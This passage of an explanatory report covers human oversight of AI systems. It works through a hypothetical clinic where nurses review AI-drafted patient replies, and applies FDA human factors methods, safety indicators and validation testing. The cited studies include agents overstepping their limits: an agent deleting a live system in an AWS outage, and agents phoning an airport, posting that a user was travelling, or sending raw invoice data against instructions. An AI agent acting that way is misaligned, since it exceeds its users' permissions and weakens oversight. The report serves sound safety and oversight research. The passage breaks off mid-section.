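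FDA's list focuses more on the person at the screen. It would prompt the clinic's developer to ask whether nurses review drafts at a shared desk with a ringing phone, and whether they can press "approve" without scrolling to the end of a long draft. The Dagstuhl headings allow for these questions but are less likely to prompt them. FDA also warns that changing the design usually works better than changing the labelling or training, because people may not have the label to hand or remember the training. This weakens a plan that depends heavily on "trained nurses".

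The device list is less useful for describing organisation. FDA's examples of environmental conditions are mostly physical, and none concerns staffing or queue length. The list also doesn't cover whoever supervises the user. An infusion pump's maker can often leave these out because the nurse is there to operate the pump, but in the clinic the nurse is one of the safeguards, so the developer needs both lists.

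### From assumptions to indicators

To make the description measurable, the developer can treat each part of it as an assumption that might be false. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) develops this method for engineering in general, borrowing from a planning technique that the research organisation RAND devised for the US Army. Engineers list the assumptions on which they judged a system safe and give each one an indicator that would show it failing. They also record how and when somebody will check each indicator, and what that person will do if the assumption no longer holds. The aim is to find assumptions that were wrong from the beginning, which in supervision are launch gaps, and assumptions that became wrong later, which are oversight drift.

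Leveson would include an assumption if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. The list still has to be selective. Before it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped predict the loss.

One assumption is still missing from the clinic's plan, namely how many faulty drafts the nurses will catch. The clinic can work this out by rearranging the earlier formula for faults that get through. If *f* is again the share that are faulty and *t* is the largest share of replies that may go out with a fault, the catch rate must be at least

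1 − *t* / *f*.

If 5% of drafts are faulty and no more than 1% of replies may be, nurses must catch 80% of the faulty drafts. If the fault rate rose to 8%, they would have to catch 87.5% to stay within the same limit.

The table turns the plan into indicators. Its ranges are illustrative, and a real clinic would base them on its pilot. The four kinds of message are those that qualified for AI drafts in a University of California San Diego project described in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*.

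| Assumption | Indicator | Expected range | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse gets 120 drafts a shift | Drafts per nurse per shift | 100–130 | Above 130 on two shifts in a week |
| A nurse spends 60 seconds on each draft | Time from opening a draft to deciding | Weekly median of 50–75 seconds; under 5% of decisions take less than 20 seconds | Median below 45 seconds, or over 10% of decisions take less than 20 seconds |
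| The rota provides the reading time | Minutes reserved for review alone | 120 or more | Any shift has less than 120 |
| Only trained nurses approve drafts | Share of approvals from their accounts | 100% | Anyone else approves a draft |
| Nurses check the record for prescriptions and results | Share of these drafts for which the nurse opens the record | 90% or more | Below 80% in a week |
| The AI drafts replies only about refills, results, paperwork and general questions | Share of drafts on other matters | Under 2% | Above 5%, or any draft about urgent symptoms |
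| 5% of drafts are faulty | Faults in a monthly sample of 200 drafts that a doctor checks before any nurse sees them | 4–16 | Fewer than 4 or more than 16 |
| Nurses stop 80% of faulty drafts | Catch rate on drafts known to be faulty | 80% or more | Below 70% |
| Nurses correct or reject a few drafts every shift | Approval rate, ignoring changes of wording alone | 90–96% | Above 98% in a week |
| A senior nurse reviews the figures | Weekly reviews completed | Every week | One review missed |

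Some of these thresholds follow from arithmetic. At a true fault rate of 5%, a sample of 200 would contain between 4 and 16 faults more than 95% of the time. The clinic should also investigate an unusually low count, because nurses may catch a smaller share of faults once faults become rare. Five shifts produce 600 drafts, of which about 30 should be faulty. If nurses approve 98% of the drafts, they have stopped 12. Even if all 12 were faulty, they would have caught only 40% of the faulty drafts. Other thresholds are matters of judgement, and smaller samples need statistical tests before anyone concludes that something has changed.

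The developer should also record which safety claim depends on each figure. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires this. The standard defines a safety performance indicator as a measurement with a threshold on which a claim in the safety case depends. A safety case is a structured argument that a product is safe enough. The clinic's main claim is that no more than 1% of replies go out with a fault. If the catch rate falls below 80% while the fault rate stays at 5%, that claim is no longer true, and the developer has to reconsider whether the clinic should use the system this way. The clinic will probably also want to know how many minutes the AI saves, but no safety claim depends on that, so it isn't in the table.

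Leveson's account of the 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, shows two ways indicators can fail. First, an audit two years earlier had recorded most of the practices that led to the accident, but the company never made sure that anyone fixed them. Second, when the plant switched off the refrigeration that kept a dangerous chemical cool, it raised the threshold of the temperature alarm to match, which removed the early warning. A clinic would do the same if it found that its nurses typically took 30 seconds and lowered the threshold to 25.

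Some evidence suggests that the method finds things people would otherwise miss. Leveson reports a trial by Dokas and colleagues at a drinking-water plant, where a related procedure produced 43 warning signs. Staff were already using only six of them, and the plant adopted 14 into its safety system. This shows that staff considered the new signs worth watching, but not that the signs predict accidents.

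### If the rota gives one hour

Reading 120 drafts at 60 seconds each takes two hours. If the clinic's rota gives the nurse only one hour, the plan is unworkable from the start. The developer could find this launch gap by asking for a copy of the rota.

The nurse could spend 30 seconds on each draft. But at a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 60-word message and a 100-word draft take 40 seconds to read, so the nurse wouldn't have time to read both, let alone open the record. The nurse could instead read half the drafts properly and approve the rest unread. Of the six faulty drafts expected in a shift, three would then be approved unread and the nurse would miss 20% of the other three, making 3.6 faulty replies per shift instead of the planned 1.2. A nurse who kept reviewing every draft properly would leave 60 drafts waiting after each shift, and after five shifts the backlog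 would take five hours to read.

These responses can look alike in a summary. A nurse who spends 30 seconds on every draft has the same average review time as one who reads half of them for 58 seconds and dismisses the other half in 2 seconds. The table therefore counts very quick decisions separately.

Even two hours may be too little. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports research at New York University in which AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply normally took nearly five minutes. That time includes writing as well as checking, so it doesn't prove that 60 seconds is too short for a check. But a nurse who catches 80% of the faulty drafts has to correct about five replies a shift. At nearly five minutes each, the corrections add more than 20 minutes that the plan doesn't include.

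### Systems whose uses nobody can list

The developer in this example knows that the output is a reply to a patient and that a nurse will read it. The developer of a general-purpose assistant knows neither, and so can't fill in even the first box of the Dagstuhl template, the task. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many AI agents interact, and that such systems may also need guardrails that developers build in before deployment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the in-, on- and over-the-loop models all date from systems that classify something and give the result to a person.

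Organisations can partly solve this by dividing the work. Gaube and colleagues let each organisation complete only the parts of the template it is responsible for. A company that builds a reply-drafting product on someone else's general model knows the task and can write a plan like the clinic's. The model's developer can supply what stays the same across uses, such as known types of failure and what the logs record. This doesn't work when a nurse pastes patients' messages into an ordinary chatbot on their own initiative, because nobody has written a plan for that use.

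Developers of agents can also describe supervision by action instead of by purpose. The maker of a coding agent can't foresee every project, but it can list actions such as deleting files, spending money, sending messages and changing a live system. For each action, it can specify who must approve and what the approval request must show. "A second person approves every deletion on a live system" can be measured on any project, and it would have applied to the AWS outage. This approach does little for a system that only gives advice, because the harm there comes from someone believing a wrong answer.

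Leveson's method includes "signposts" for uses that emerge later, which are changes that planners identify in advance as reasons to revise the safety controls. A developer could decide before release to write a separate plan once a hospital signs up or medical questions exceed a set share of traffic. Someone has to be able to see the change, and a developer may not see it if customers run the model on their own computers.

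## Predicting use errors and shortcuts before release

The clinic's plan sets out what nurses should do with each AI draft. Before release, the developer also has to predict what nurses are likely to do instead, and which of those departures could hurt a patient. Device makers do this with a use-related risk analysis, which they start early in design and keep updating.

### The steps and the table

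FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft for drugs and for products that combine a drug with a device, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. List every task involved in using the product, including "knowledge tasks", in which the user has to understand the instructions rather than handle anything.
2. For each task, list the errors that people could reasonably make. The simplest is not doing the task at all.
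3. Trace each error to the harm it could cause, both if it happens once and if it keeps happening.
4. Rate the severity of the harm, and decide whether the task is critical.
5. Assign controls that remove or reduce the risk.
6. Record how somebody has tested each control, or will test it.
7. Update the analysis when the design changes or new risks appear, including after release.

The draft's worked example is an auto-injector whose user has to hold a button down for ten seconds. Letting go early delivers less than the full dose, which may worsen the user's symptoms even if it happens only once, so holding the button is a critical task. The maker controls this risk with an instruction to hold the button until it clicks, which it tests in its validation study. Pulling off the cap isn't critical, because the drug isn't urgent and a short delay does little harm. For these combination products,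 a task is critical if an error could cause any harm, whereas for ordinary devices the harm has to be serious.

FDA's May 2026 guidance on devices recommends a table with nine columns: task number, user task, possible use error, hazardous situation, potential harm to the patient or operator, severity of that harm, whether the task is critical, risk control measures, and the method for validating those measures. The table in its predecessor, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), had eight columns, without a separate one for the hazardous situation.

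The extra column is useful for AI supervision because several things can happen between a reviewer's mistake and an injury. If a nurse approves a faulty draft, the hazardous situation is that a patient has wrong instructions. The patient can be harmed only by acting on them, and a pharmacist might still step in. A clinic can also count wrong instructions, but it may never hear about the injuries.

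### Severity before probability

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. Engineers can estimate the probability that a component will fail by running many copies of it. They can't estimate the probability of a use error this way, so FDA relies on severity to decide which use errors need attention.

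The clinic example shows why a guess about how often nurses miss errors is of little use. A nurse who reviews 120 drafts a shift reviews about 30,000 in a year of 250 shifts. If the developer's team guesses that a nurse will let through a dangerous dose once in 10,000 drafts, it will expect three patients a year to be affected. If the true rate is once in 1,000, there will be 30. The team can't determine the true rate through discussion, and the lower guess is more convenient for it.

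With AI, the probability of a use error also changes with the model. In the earlier example of a diligent reviewer, the catch rate fell from 75% to 44% when faults became five times rarer. A probability measured in a pilot could therefore be out of date after the first update, although the severity of an error, such as a fatal dose, would stay the same.

Likelihood still matters in the method, because FDA accepts controls that make an error less likely, and developers can measure some of these probabilities once a product is in use. FDA's 2022 draft also recommends that makers describe each level of severity. Under the draft, an injury is serious if it is life-threatening, causes permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.

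### Where the entries come from

The developer starts with a task analysis, which breaks use of the product into steps. In FDA's example, the user of a home blood glucose meter inserts a test strip, lances a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the result, interprets it and decides what to do. The last few steps are mostly mental, as are nearly all the important steps in the clinic. There, a nurse reads the patient's message and the draft, compares the draft with the record where necessary, judges whether it is faulty, and then approves, corrects, rejects or passes it on. An analyst who listed only the clicks would miss most of the possible errors. FDA suggests asking what the user has to perceive, understand and physically do at each step.

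The analysis also has to cover people other than the nurse, such as the senior nurse who reads the weekly figures and the manager who chooses the software's settings. This is a small extension, because device makers already count installers and maintenance staff as users.

Two techniques help a team find errors. In failure mode and effects analysis, the team starts from each user action and asks what could go wrong with it. In fault tree analysis, the team starts from a bad outcome and works back to its causes. A team that starts from "the nurse approves the draft" will probably think of a nurse who approves too quickly. It is more likely to think of a wrong entry in the record, or a setting that lets drafts skip review, if it starts from "a patient takes ten times the right dose". Neither technique involves real users, so the FDA wants teams to supplement both with simulated use.

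Known problems with similar products are an easy source of entries. For devices, FDA recommends complaint files, recall notices, its public database of adverse events, and the knowledge of training and sales staff. The clinic's developer could begin with the experiment in which physicians submitted 35% to 45% of faulty drafts unedited. Research on AI in medicine can also suggest when errors are likely. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI that supports clinical decisions, describes over-reliance as worst under time pressure and when the system has been accurate before. It also includes an easily overlooked error, treating the absence of an alert as reassurance that nothing is wrong.

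Observing the workplace reveals practices that nobody would report as a problem. In FDA's version, contextual inquiry, observers watch people use an existing product in its usual setting and ask why they use it as they do. Koppel and colleagues found patients' barcodes stuck to doorjambs this way. The clinic's developer could watch nurses answer messages before the AI is introduced, and might see that they rarely open the record for a routine refill, a habit that would make a launch gap likely.

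Interviews can then explore the reasons. The FDA notes that people may discuss some things more readily alone than in a group. Shortcuts are clearly one of them, especially if a manager is present.

The last source is early trials, which FDA calls formative evaluations. A developer can talk users through a mock-up while they think aloud, or let them work with a prototype on invented cases. Company employees may take part at this stage, but FDA cautions that participants can be unrealistically careful or well trained. This is a serious limitation for AI supervision, because a nurse who reviews 20 drafts with a researcher watching will probably read all of them. The trial may reveal a confusing screen but is unlikely to reveal a habit that takes weeks to form. Even if nobody skips reading in a trial, the developer should keep that error in the table.

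### Three rows for the clinic

The table below applies FDA's columns, shown as rows, to three errors in the hypothetical clinic. Severity runs from 1 (inconvenience) to 5 (death). The wrong dose involves methotrexate, which people with arthritis usually take once a week and which can kill them if they take it every day.

| | Approving without reading | Missing a wrong dose | Switching on bulk approval |
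|---|---|---|---|
| **Task number** | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| **User task** | Nurse reads the draft before deciding | Nurse compares a prescription reply with the record | Manager chooses the approval settings |
| **Possible use error** | Nurse recognises a familiar kind of reply and approves it unread | Nurse reads a fluent draft and does not notice that "once a week" has become "once a day" | Manager lets nurses approve the whole queue with one click, to clear a backlog |
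| **Hazardous situation** | A patient receives a reply that nobody has checked | A patient has written instructions to take methotrexate every day | Every faulty draft in the queue goes out, about six per 120-draft shift |
| **Potential harm** | Wrong or delayed treatment, including overdose | Fatal overdose | Wrong or delayed treatment for several patients, including overdose |
| **Severity** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
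| **Critical task** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Risk control measures** | Draft leaves a blank where the nurse must enter the patient's next step; software returns drafts approved in under 20 seconds | Software copies the dose from the record and blocks any draft that contradicts it; nurses practise on altered doses | No bulk approval for prescriptions or results; for other messages, a second manager must confirm it and it expires after one shift |
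| **Validation method** | Nurses work a full simulated shift that includes known faulty drafts | Engineers test the copying on past prescriptions; nurses review drafts with altered doses | Managers try to clear a simulated backlog |

All three errors get the highest severity rating because any unread draft could contain a fatal dose. When an AI writes about medicines, nearly every task involving its text is critical, so severity alone no longer shows the developer where to start.

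Teams can also rank errors by how many faulty drafts each one can release. When a nurse approves one draft unread, there is about a one in twenty chance that it is faulty. A manager who switches on bulk approval releases about six faulty drafts per nurse per shift until somebody switches it off, compared with the 1.2 that the plan allows. The settings page therefore ranks first on this measure, but a team that counted only nurses as users would have left it out of the analysis.

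The rows also depend on one another. If the software copies the dose correctly, approving a draft unread becomes less dangerous, though a patient with chest pain could still receive advice to wait a week for an appointment. humanfactors.ca reports that footnotes to FDA's table emphasise tracing each task through the rest of the human factors documents. In the clinic, the entry for approving without reading could refer to the indicator that counts decisions made in under 20 seconds, so that anyone who sees the count rise knows which harm it concerns.

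### Choosing controls

ISO 14971 ranks controls in order of preference. The first choice is a safe design, such as a connector that doesn't fit the wrong socket. Protective measures, such as guards, interlocks and alerts, come second. Information, including warnings, instructions and training, comes last. FDA adopts this order and adds that a single control is often only partly effective, so a hazard may need several.

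For the methotrexate error, the safest design has the software insert the dose from the record, so the AI model never writes it. Blocking a draft that contradicts the record is a protective measure, and teaching nurses to distrust fluent text is safety information. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to start with the training because it requires no engineering.

Experiments with medical images suggest that neither experience nor warnings reliably stop people from following wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a randomised experiment in which people read mammograms with computer advice that was sometimes deliberately wrong. When the advice was right, accuracy was around 80%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. The same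 review describes a study of chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the researchers had told them, much as a warning label would, that the system was unreliable.

Neither study involved written replies, and checking a dose against a record is easier than reading a mammogram. But *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that people are more likely to accept a recommendation uncritically when it is fluent and coherent, and that persuasive writing can hide uncertainty.

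Some safeguards are weaker than they look. The consultancy Emergo by UL, discussing FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, suggests displaying the AI's confidence and making users check its work when confidence falls below a threshold. This helps with faults the model is unsure about. It could make faults more dangerous when the model is confident, because nurses might take the absence of a forced check as a sign that the draft is safe. *MDEF-AI* describes this error. *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* recommends requiring clinicians to confirm or edit any content with clinical consequences. Requiring an edit is probably stronger, because clinicians can get used to confirming without checking.

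Controls can also create hazards, and FDA wants makers to test for this. If filling in the blank adds five seconds per draft, it uses up ten minutes of the two hours the nurse has for 120 drafts. The nurse may make up that time by reading less carefully.

As an example of safe design, FDA recommends automating functions that people tend to get wrong. This works well for copying a dose from a record, since engineers can test the copying exhaustively. But a developer could also use it to justify having a second AI model check the drafts instead of the nurse. That model would make errors of its own, and somebody would have to supervise it.

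### The seven-risk guide for AI devices

A standard device analysis can leave out errors that are characteristic of AI. *Evaluation of Human Factors-Related Risks in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which Rebecca Mathias and colleagues published in the journal NEJM AI in 2026, offers manufacturers and regulators a guide to them. The researchers drew on usability and safety standards, regulatory guidance, the literature and discussions with experts. They concluded that current approval requirements only partly address these risks. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) lists seven:

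- Users misunderstand outputs, partly because the system is opaque.
- Users trust the system too much or too little, and in the second case ignore relevant advice.
- Users adopt recommendations uncritically, which researchers call automation bias.
- Users lose skills.
- Users suffer technostress, the strain of working with the technology.
- The device's use spreads beyond its original medical purpose, known as indication creep.
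- Users make errors because the system has changed or has several operating modes.

Several of these risks fit easily into a use-related risk analysis. A clinic nurse who moves between two sites, one with bulk approval and one without, could release a whole queue by mistake. This is an operating-mode error and is easy to enter as a row in the analysis. It is also useful to include the risk of too little trust, because a team worried about careless approval may forget the nurse who rewrites every draft and falls two days behind.

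Skill loss, technostress and indication creep are harder to place because they develop over time and don't belong to any one task. For these, the guide relies more on steps taken after release, recommending that manufacturers monitor patterns of use, misuse and over-reliance, and tell users about changes to the system so that they can adjust how they work. It also recommends stating clearly who the users are and which tasks belong to the person or the AI. The list is a sensible prompt for a team filling in the table, but the researchers have not yet tested it on real devices, which they plan to do next.

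### Uses outside medicine and uses nobody foresaw

Outside medicine, a developer can follow the same steps but has to change some definitions. In the AWS outage, the task would be "the engineer sets the agent's permissions", the use error "the engineer grants more access than the job needs", and the hazardous situation "the agent can delete a live system". The outage interrupted a customer tool but injured nobody, so the task would not be critical on FDA's scale. Amazon would need its own scale, covering things like lost data and the number of customers affected.

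The definition of a critical task also covers only harm to "the patient or user". When a company uses AI to sort job applications, the people most at risk are the applicants, who are neither patients nor users. The developer has to add applicants to the definition. Otherwise, it could rate an error that excludes thousands of qualified people as harmless because the error doesn't harm the recruiter who made it. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two overseers would rely on each other. The developer would list this in the table as an omission.

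Like the supervision plan, the method is weakest when the developer can't list the tasks. If a nurse uses the reply software to draft a discharge summary, the table has no row for that task, even if the team considered replies carefully. The maker of a coding agent can list dangerous actions instead of tasks, with a row for each. For a general assistant that only gives advice, the developer can include broad rows such as "user acts on medical advice without checking it". These rows identify a risk but are too general to suggest a specific control or test.

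### Gradual change

Each row of the table describes one task going wrong, but supervision can also deteriorate without any of the listed errors. Suppose the clinic raises the number of drafts from 120 to 130 a shift and keeps the same two hours, so each draft gets about 55 seconds instead of 60. Over some months the nurses also become a little less attentive, and their catch rate drops from 80% to 70%. The workload is still within the clinic's expected range, and the catch rate has not fallen far enough to trigger an investigation, but 1.5% of replies now go out with a fault, above the 1% limit.

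FDA's instruction to consider repeated errors covers only part of this. It addresses the effect of repeating the same mistake, such as a nurse overlooking a missing blood-test reminder every month until the patient is harmed. The mistake could become more likely over that time without changing the row.

A fault tree can show when several safeguards rely on the same thing. In the clinic, the nurses' reading, the returned drafts and the senior nurse's weekly review all need staff time, so one budget cut could weaken all of them. The developer can also ask about each task twice, for a nurse's first week and for the sixth month. The second answer will be partly guesswork, but to give it, the team must decide which changes to look for after release.

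### Shortcuts labelled as abnormal use

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the maker did not intend but could have predicted from how people ordinarily behave. The FDA asks manufacturers to evaluate this misuse as far as they can, including use by people the product was not designed for, and to warn about it in the labelling. By definition, interface design cannot address abnormal use, so a developer that classifies a shortcut as abnormal can leave it out of the design work.

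Regulation adds to the temptation to overlook foreseeable errors, because a company that recognises fewer of them may have less to submit. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that the maker of a new device with no critical tasks submits a written rationale, whereas critical tasks can mean submitting a full report with validation testing. Lenz expects some disagreement between FDA and industry over how much testing a device needs.

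Gaps in the vocabulary have made it easier to overlook deliberate shortcuts. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, points out that users can make mistakes even during what the international usability standard defines as normal use. An article from the trade show Medtec China describes behaviour that earlier definitions left between normal and abnormal use, including violations that reasonable controls could prevent. Approving drafts without reading them is one such violation. A team that recorded only honest mistakes and treated all deliberate behaviour as abnormal would have no category for it.

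*The Misuse of Product Misuse* (2019), an article on American consumer law, objects to producers limiting their liability by calling every departure from the instructions wrongful. It describes penalising people for reasonable but unintended uses as "little more than victim blaming". The article is about who pays after an injury, but a developer can prepare the same defence before release by writing "nurses must read every draft" in the manual. If the rota makes this impossible, the instruction does more to protect the developer from liability than to keep the patient safe.

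One safeguard is to require the team to explain in writing, for each error it wants to classify as abnormal, why no further change to the interface would be reasonable. Bulk approval would not qualify as abnormal, because the developer built the switch that allows it. A nurse approving drafts through a colleague's account might qualify. But if interviews had shown that half the clinic shares one login because signing in takes two minutes, the developer would have to treat the sharing as foreseeable and fix the sign-in.

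## Testing reviewers before release

In a use-related risk analysis, the test listed for a critical task is usually a human factors validation, in which observers watch representative users work with the finished product. The clinic's plan depends on nurses catching 80% of faulty drafts, but that figure is a guess until someone tests nurses on drafts with known faults.

### What FDA asks for

FDA set out the method in its 2016 guidance. None of the changes that Research Collective lists in the August 2026 revision concerns validation testing, and Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the core expectations as unchanged. The main ones are these:

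- **Participants.** They represent the intended users, with at least 15 from each distinct group. Groups are distinct if they perform different tasks, or if their characteristics would affect how they use the product. The manufacturer's employees can't take part, except in rare cases where they are the only users.
- **Product.** Participants use the final design, including its labels and instructions.
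- **Tasks.** They perform every critical task. Rare situations deserve particular attention if an error in them could do serious harm. The manufacturer defines success for each task beforehand.
- **Conditions.** The setting is realistic enough for the results to apply to actual use, with dim light, several alarms or other work to do if users would face them.
- **Training.** Participants get the training that real users will get. An hour or more then passes, sometimes days, because people forget.
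- **No help.** Participants work on their own. FDA accepts "thinking aloud" in early trials but not here, because people don't use products that way.

The clinic has three distinct groups: nurses who approve drafts, senior nurses who read the weekly figures, and managers who choose the settings. FDA's minimum would therefore be 45 people.

Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which someone makes a mistake but recovers before it does harm. Afterwards, they interview each participant with open, neutral questions and ask about every error they saw. The FDA doesn't let interviews replace observation, because people can make several errors without noticing any. Programmers can also miss their own errors. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Dhanorkar et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was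 secure.

The manufacturer then looks for the root cause of each error. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start flushing an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. The observers can't tell why, but in interviews the three say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again, and the error disappears. In another example, a user ignores a warning that the device is overheating because it has given so many false alarms. FDA lists reducing the false alarms as the first remedy, ahead of a stronger warning in the manual or more training.

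A manufacturer that responds to a serious error with better instructions or extra training has to show with new test data that they work. The FDA doesn't accept a promise to fix a known design flaw in the next version.

A manufacturer can justify leaving an error uncorrected in two ways. The first is that the error was a "test artifact", caused by test conditions that differ from real use. For example, a participant might not check an expiry date because nobody expects to be handed expired parts in a test. FDA warns that if a manufacturer needs this explanation often, the test was probably too unrealistic. The second is that no further redesign would help and the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. FDA's example is a blood glucose meter whose users knew they should disinfect the finger first but skipped it because "that's just not how I do it".

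An AI developer should be cautious about using that second explanation. The meter still measures glucose if the user skips the wipe, but if a nurse says the same about reading drafts, the clinic has lost the safeguard the developer relied on when it released the product.

### What 15 people can show

If an error affects a share *p* of users, the chance that at least one of *n* participants will make it is

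1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing at least once an error that affects 10% of users, a 54% chance for one that affects 5%, and a 14% chance for one that affects 1%. If none of the 15 makes the error, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing no errors. To exclude a rate of 1% with the same confidence, the developer would need about 299 participants, none of whom makes the error.

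The FDA's minimum comes from a 2003 experiment by Faulkner in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems, and 97% on average. Doubling the sample to 30 raised the average only to 99%. These figures fit the formula if most of the problems were common, because a problem has to affect about 21% of users for a group of 15 to have a 97% chance of revealing it.

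FDA describes validation as mainly qualitative, intended to find which part of the interface leads people into error and why, rather than to measure how often errors occur. That usually makes sense for an infusion pump, because the manufacturer can redesign a confusing screen after seeing three people misread it.

The developer also needs to measure how often reviewers miss faults, because the clinic's safety claim depends on that rate. Almost every reviewer will eventually miss one, so the developer learns little from a single miss. Suppose 15 nurses each work one simulated shift of 120 drafts, 6 of them faulty. If they catch 72 of the 90 faults, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. The developer could not be confident that the plan's requirement had been met.

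Even that interval is too narrow, because it treats the 90 decisions as independent. A careless nurse will tend to miss several faults and a careful one very few. If this halves the effective number of decisions, the interval widens to between 66% and 89%. Measuring the catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 250 independent decisions. With the same halving, that requires about 500 faulty drafts, or more than 80 nurses working one shift each. The developer therefore needs a small test with thorough interviews to find out why nurses miss faults, and a larger one to find out how many they miss.

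### Fitting the test to supervision

The FDA's rules about realism apply to AI, but a supervision test also has to reproduce some conditions that matter less for a pump, such as how rarely faults occur. In the earlier signal detection example, a diligent reviewer's catch rate fell from 75% to 44% as faults became rarer. The same reviewer would catch about 98% if half the outputs were faulty, so a developer could get an excellent result by filling the test with faults.

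Researchers often include many faults in these tests, because otherwise they would have to pay people to look at mostly sound outputs. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about what an AI agent could do. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, and sessions lasted about 20 minutes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and the study took about 11 minutes.

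For the clinic, 6 faulty drafts in 120 would match the pilot's fault rate. But a wrong methotrexate dose might turn up only once in several thousand drafts, so a test that included it at its natural rate would be too long to run. A reasonable compromise is to keep the overall fault rate at 5% but make dangerous faults a larger share of it than in real work. The nurses would still see mostly sound drafts, and the developer would learn how they handle the most dangerous errors.

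The choice of test faults can greatly change the result. In Yan's study, 34 people had to approve or deny every action an agent proposed, and they blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. But only 4 of the 34 stopped the agent from phoning the airport to confirm a flight, probably because the call seemed helpful, while 27 stopped it from posting publicly that the user was travelling. If the study had tested only actions like the call, supervision would have looked nearly worthless. The clinic's developer should choose test faults from the rows of the risk analysis and report the catch rate for each type, since a good average could hide a type that nurses almost never notice.

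Sessions should be long enough for reviewers to settle into a routine, and should give them no more time than the rota will. For the clinic, that means the full two hours, preferably on several days, with the phone ringing as it does at the desk. Reviewers also need a chance to develop trust in the system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues provided this in the mammogram experiment mentioned earlier. Their 27 radiologists first read 10 mammograms for which the computer's suggestion was always right. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. The review cautions against applying its figures directly to practice.

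Participants should also not know what the developer is measuring. A nurse who knows that some drafts contain planted errors will hunt for them. The developer can truthfully say that it is studying how nurses work with drafted replies, get their consent to withhold some details, and explain everything at the end. Asking a nurse about an altered dose in an interview would also reveal the planted errors, so those questions have to wait until the last session is over.

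An AI developer has good reason to time reviewers even when speed doesn't matter clinically, although FDA advises manufacturers to time a task only when it does, as with a defibrillator. A nurse who approves a 100-word draft in three seconds has not read it, which is worth knowing even if the draft was sound. The developer should also count the sound drafts that nurses reject because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, an interface can reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything.

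For a coding agent, observers need to see more than the finished program. Dhanorkar et al. distinguish the code an agent produces from the actions it takes along the way, such as running commands or installing other software. The effects of those actions may never appear in the code. If a test graded only the final code, a programmer who had let the agent upload a password file could still get full marks.

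### When the interface is the cause

Reviewers sometimes have a low catch rate because the screen leaves out information they need to make a good decision, not because they are lazy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, attributes 31 of them partly to approval requests that gave too little information. For instance, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

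Hossain and colleagues tested how much the interface matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

Researchers divided participants into four groups of 20 and gave each group a different approval screen. Participants approved 55% of unsafe actions when an ordinary prompt described only the next action. They approved 43.3% when the screen showed the action's exact details, and 32.5% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps. The fourth group saw a redesigned screen that presented the same facts as the log but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect. This group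 approved 24.2% of unsafe actions.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The redesigned screen outperformed the log by about 8 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from a 20-point improvement to a 4-point deterioration, so the screen may be no better than the log. The median decision took 33 seconds with the redesigned screen and 16 with the ordinary prompt. Over 50 requests, that adds about 14 minutes, which a deployer may not be willing to allow. Participants also approved slightly fewer harmless actions with the redesigned screen, 85.8% compared with 91.7%.

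Giving users more control does not guarantee better supervision either. One group in Yan's study wrote standing rules that allowed the agent to do things like spend money, prohibited it from doing so, or required it to ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the agent asked about. Their blocking rate for excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action separately, yet they felt just as much in control. A developer that relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the difference.

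### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test of how well people judge these requests. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not on which behaviour.

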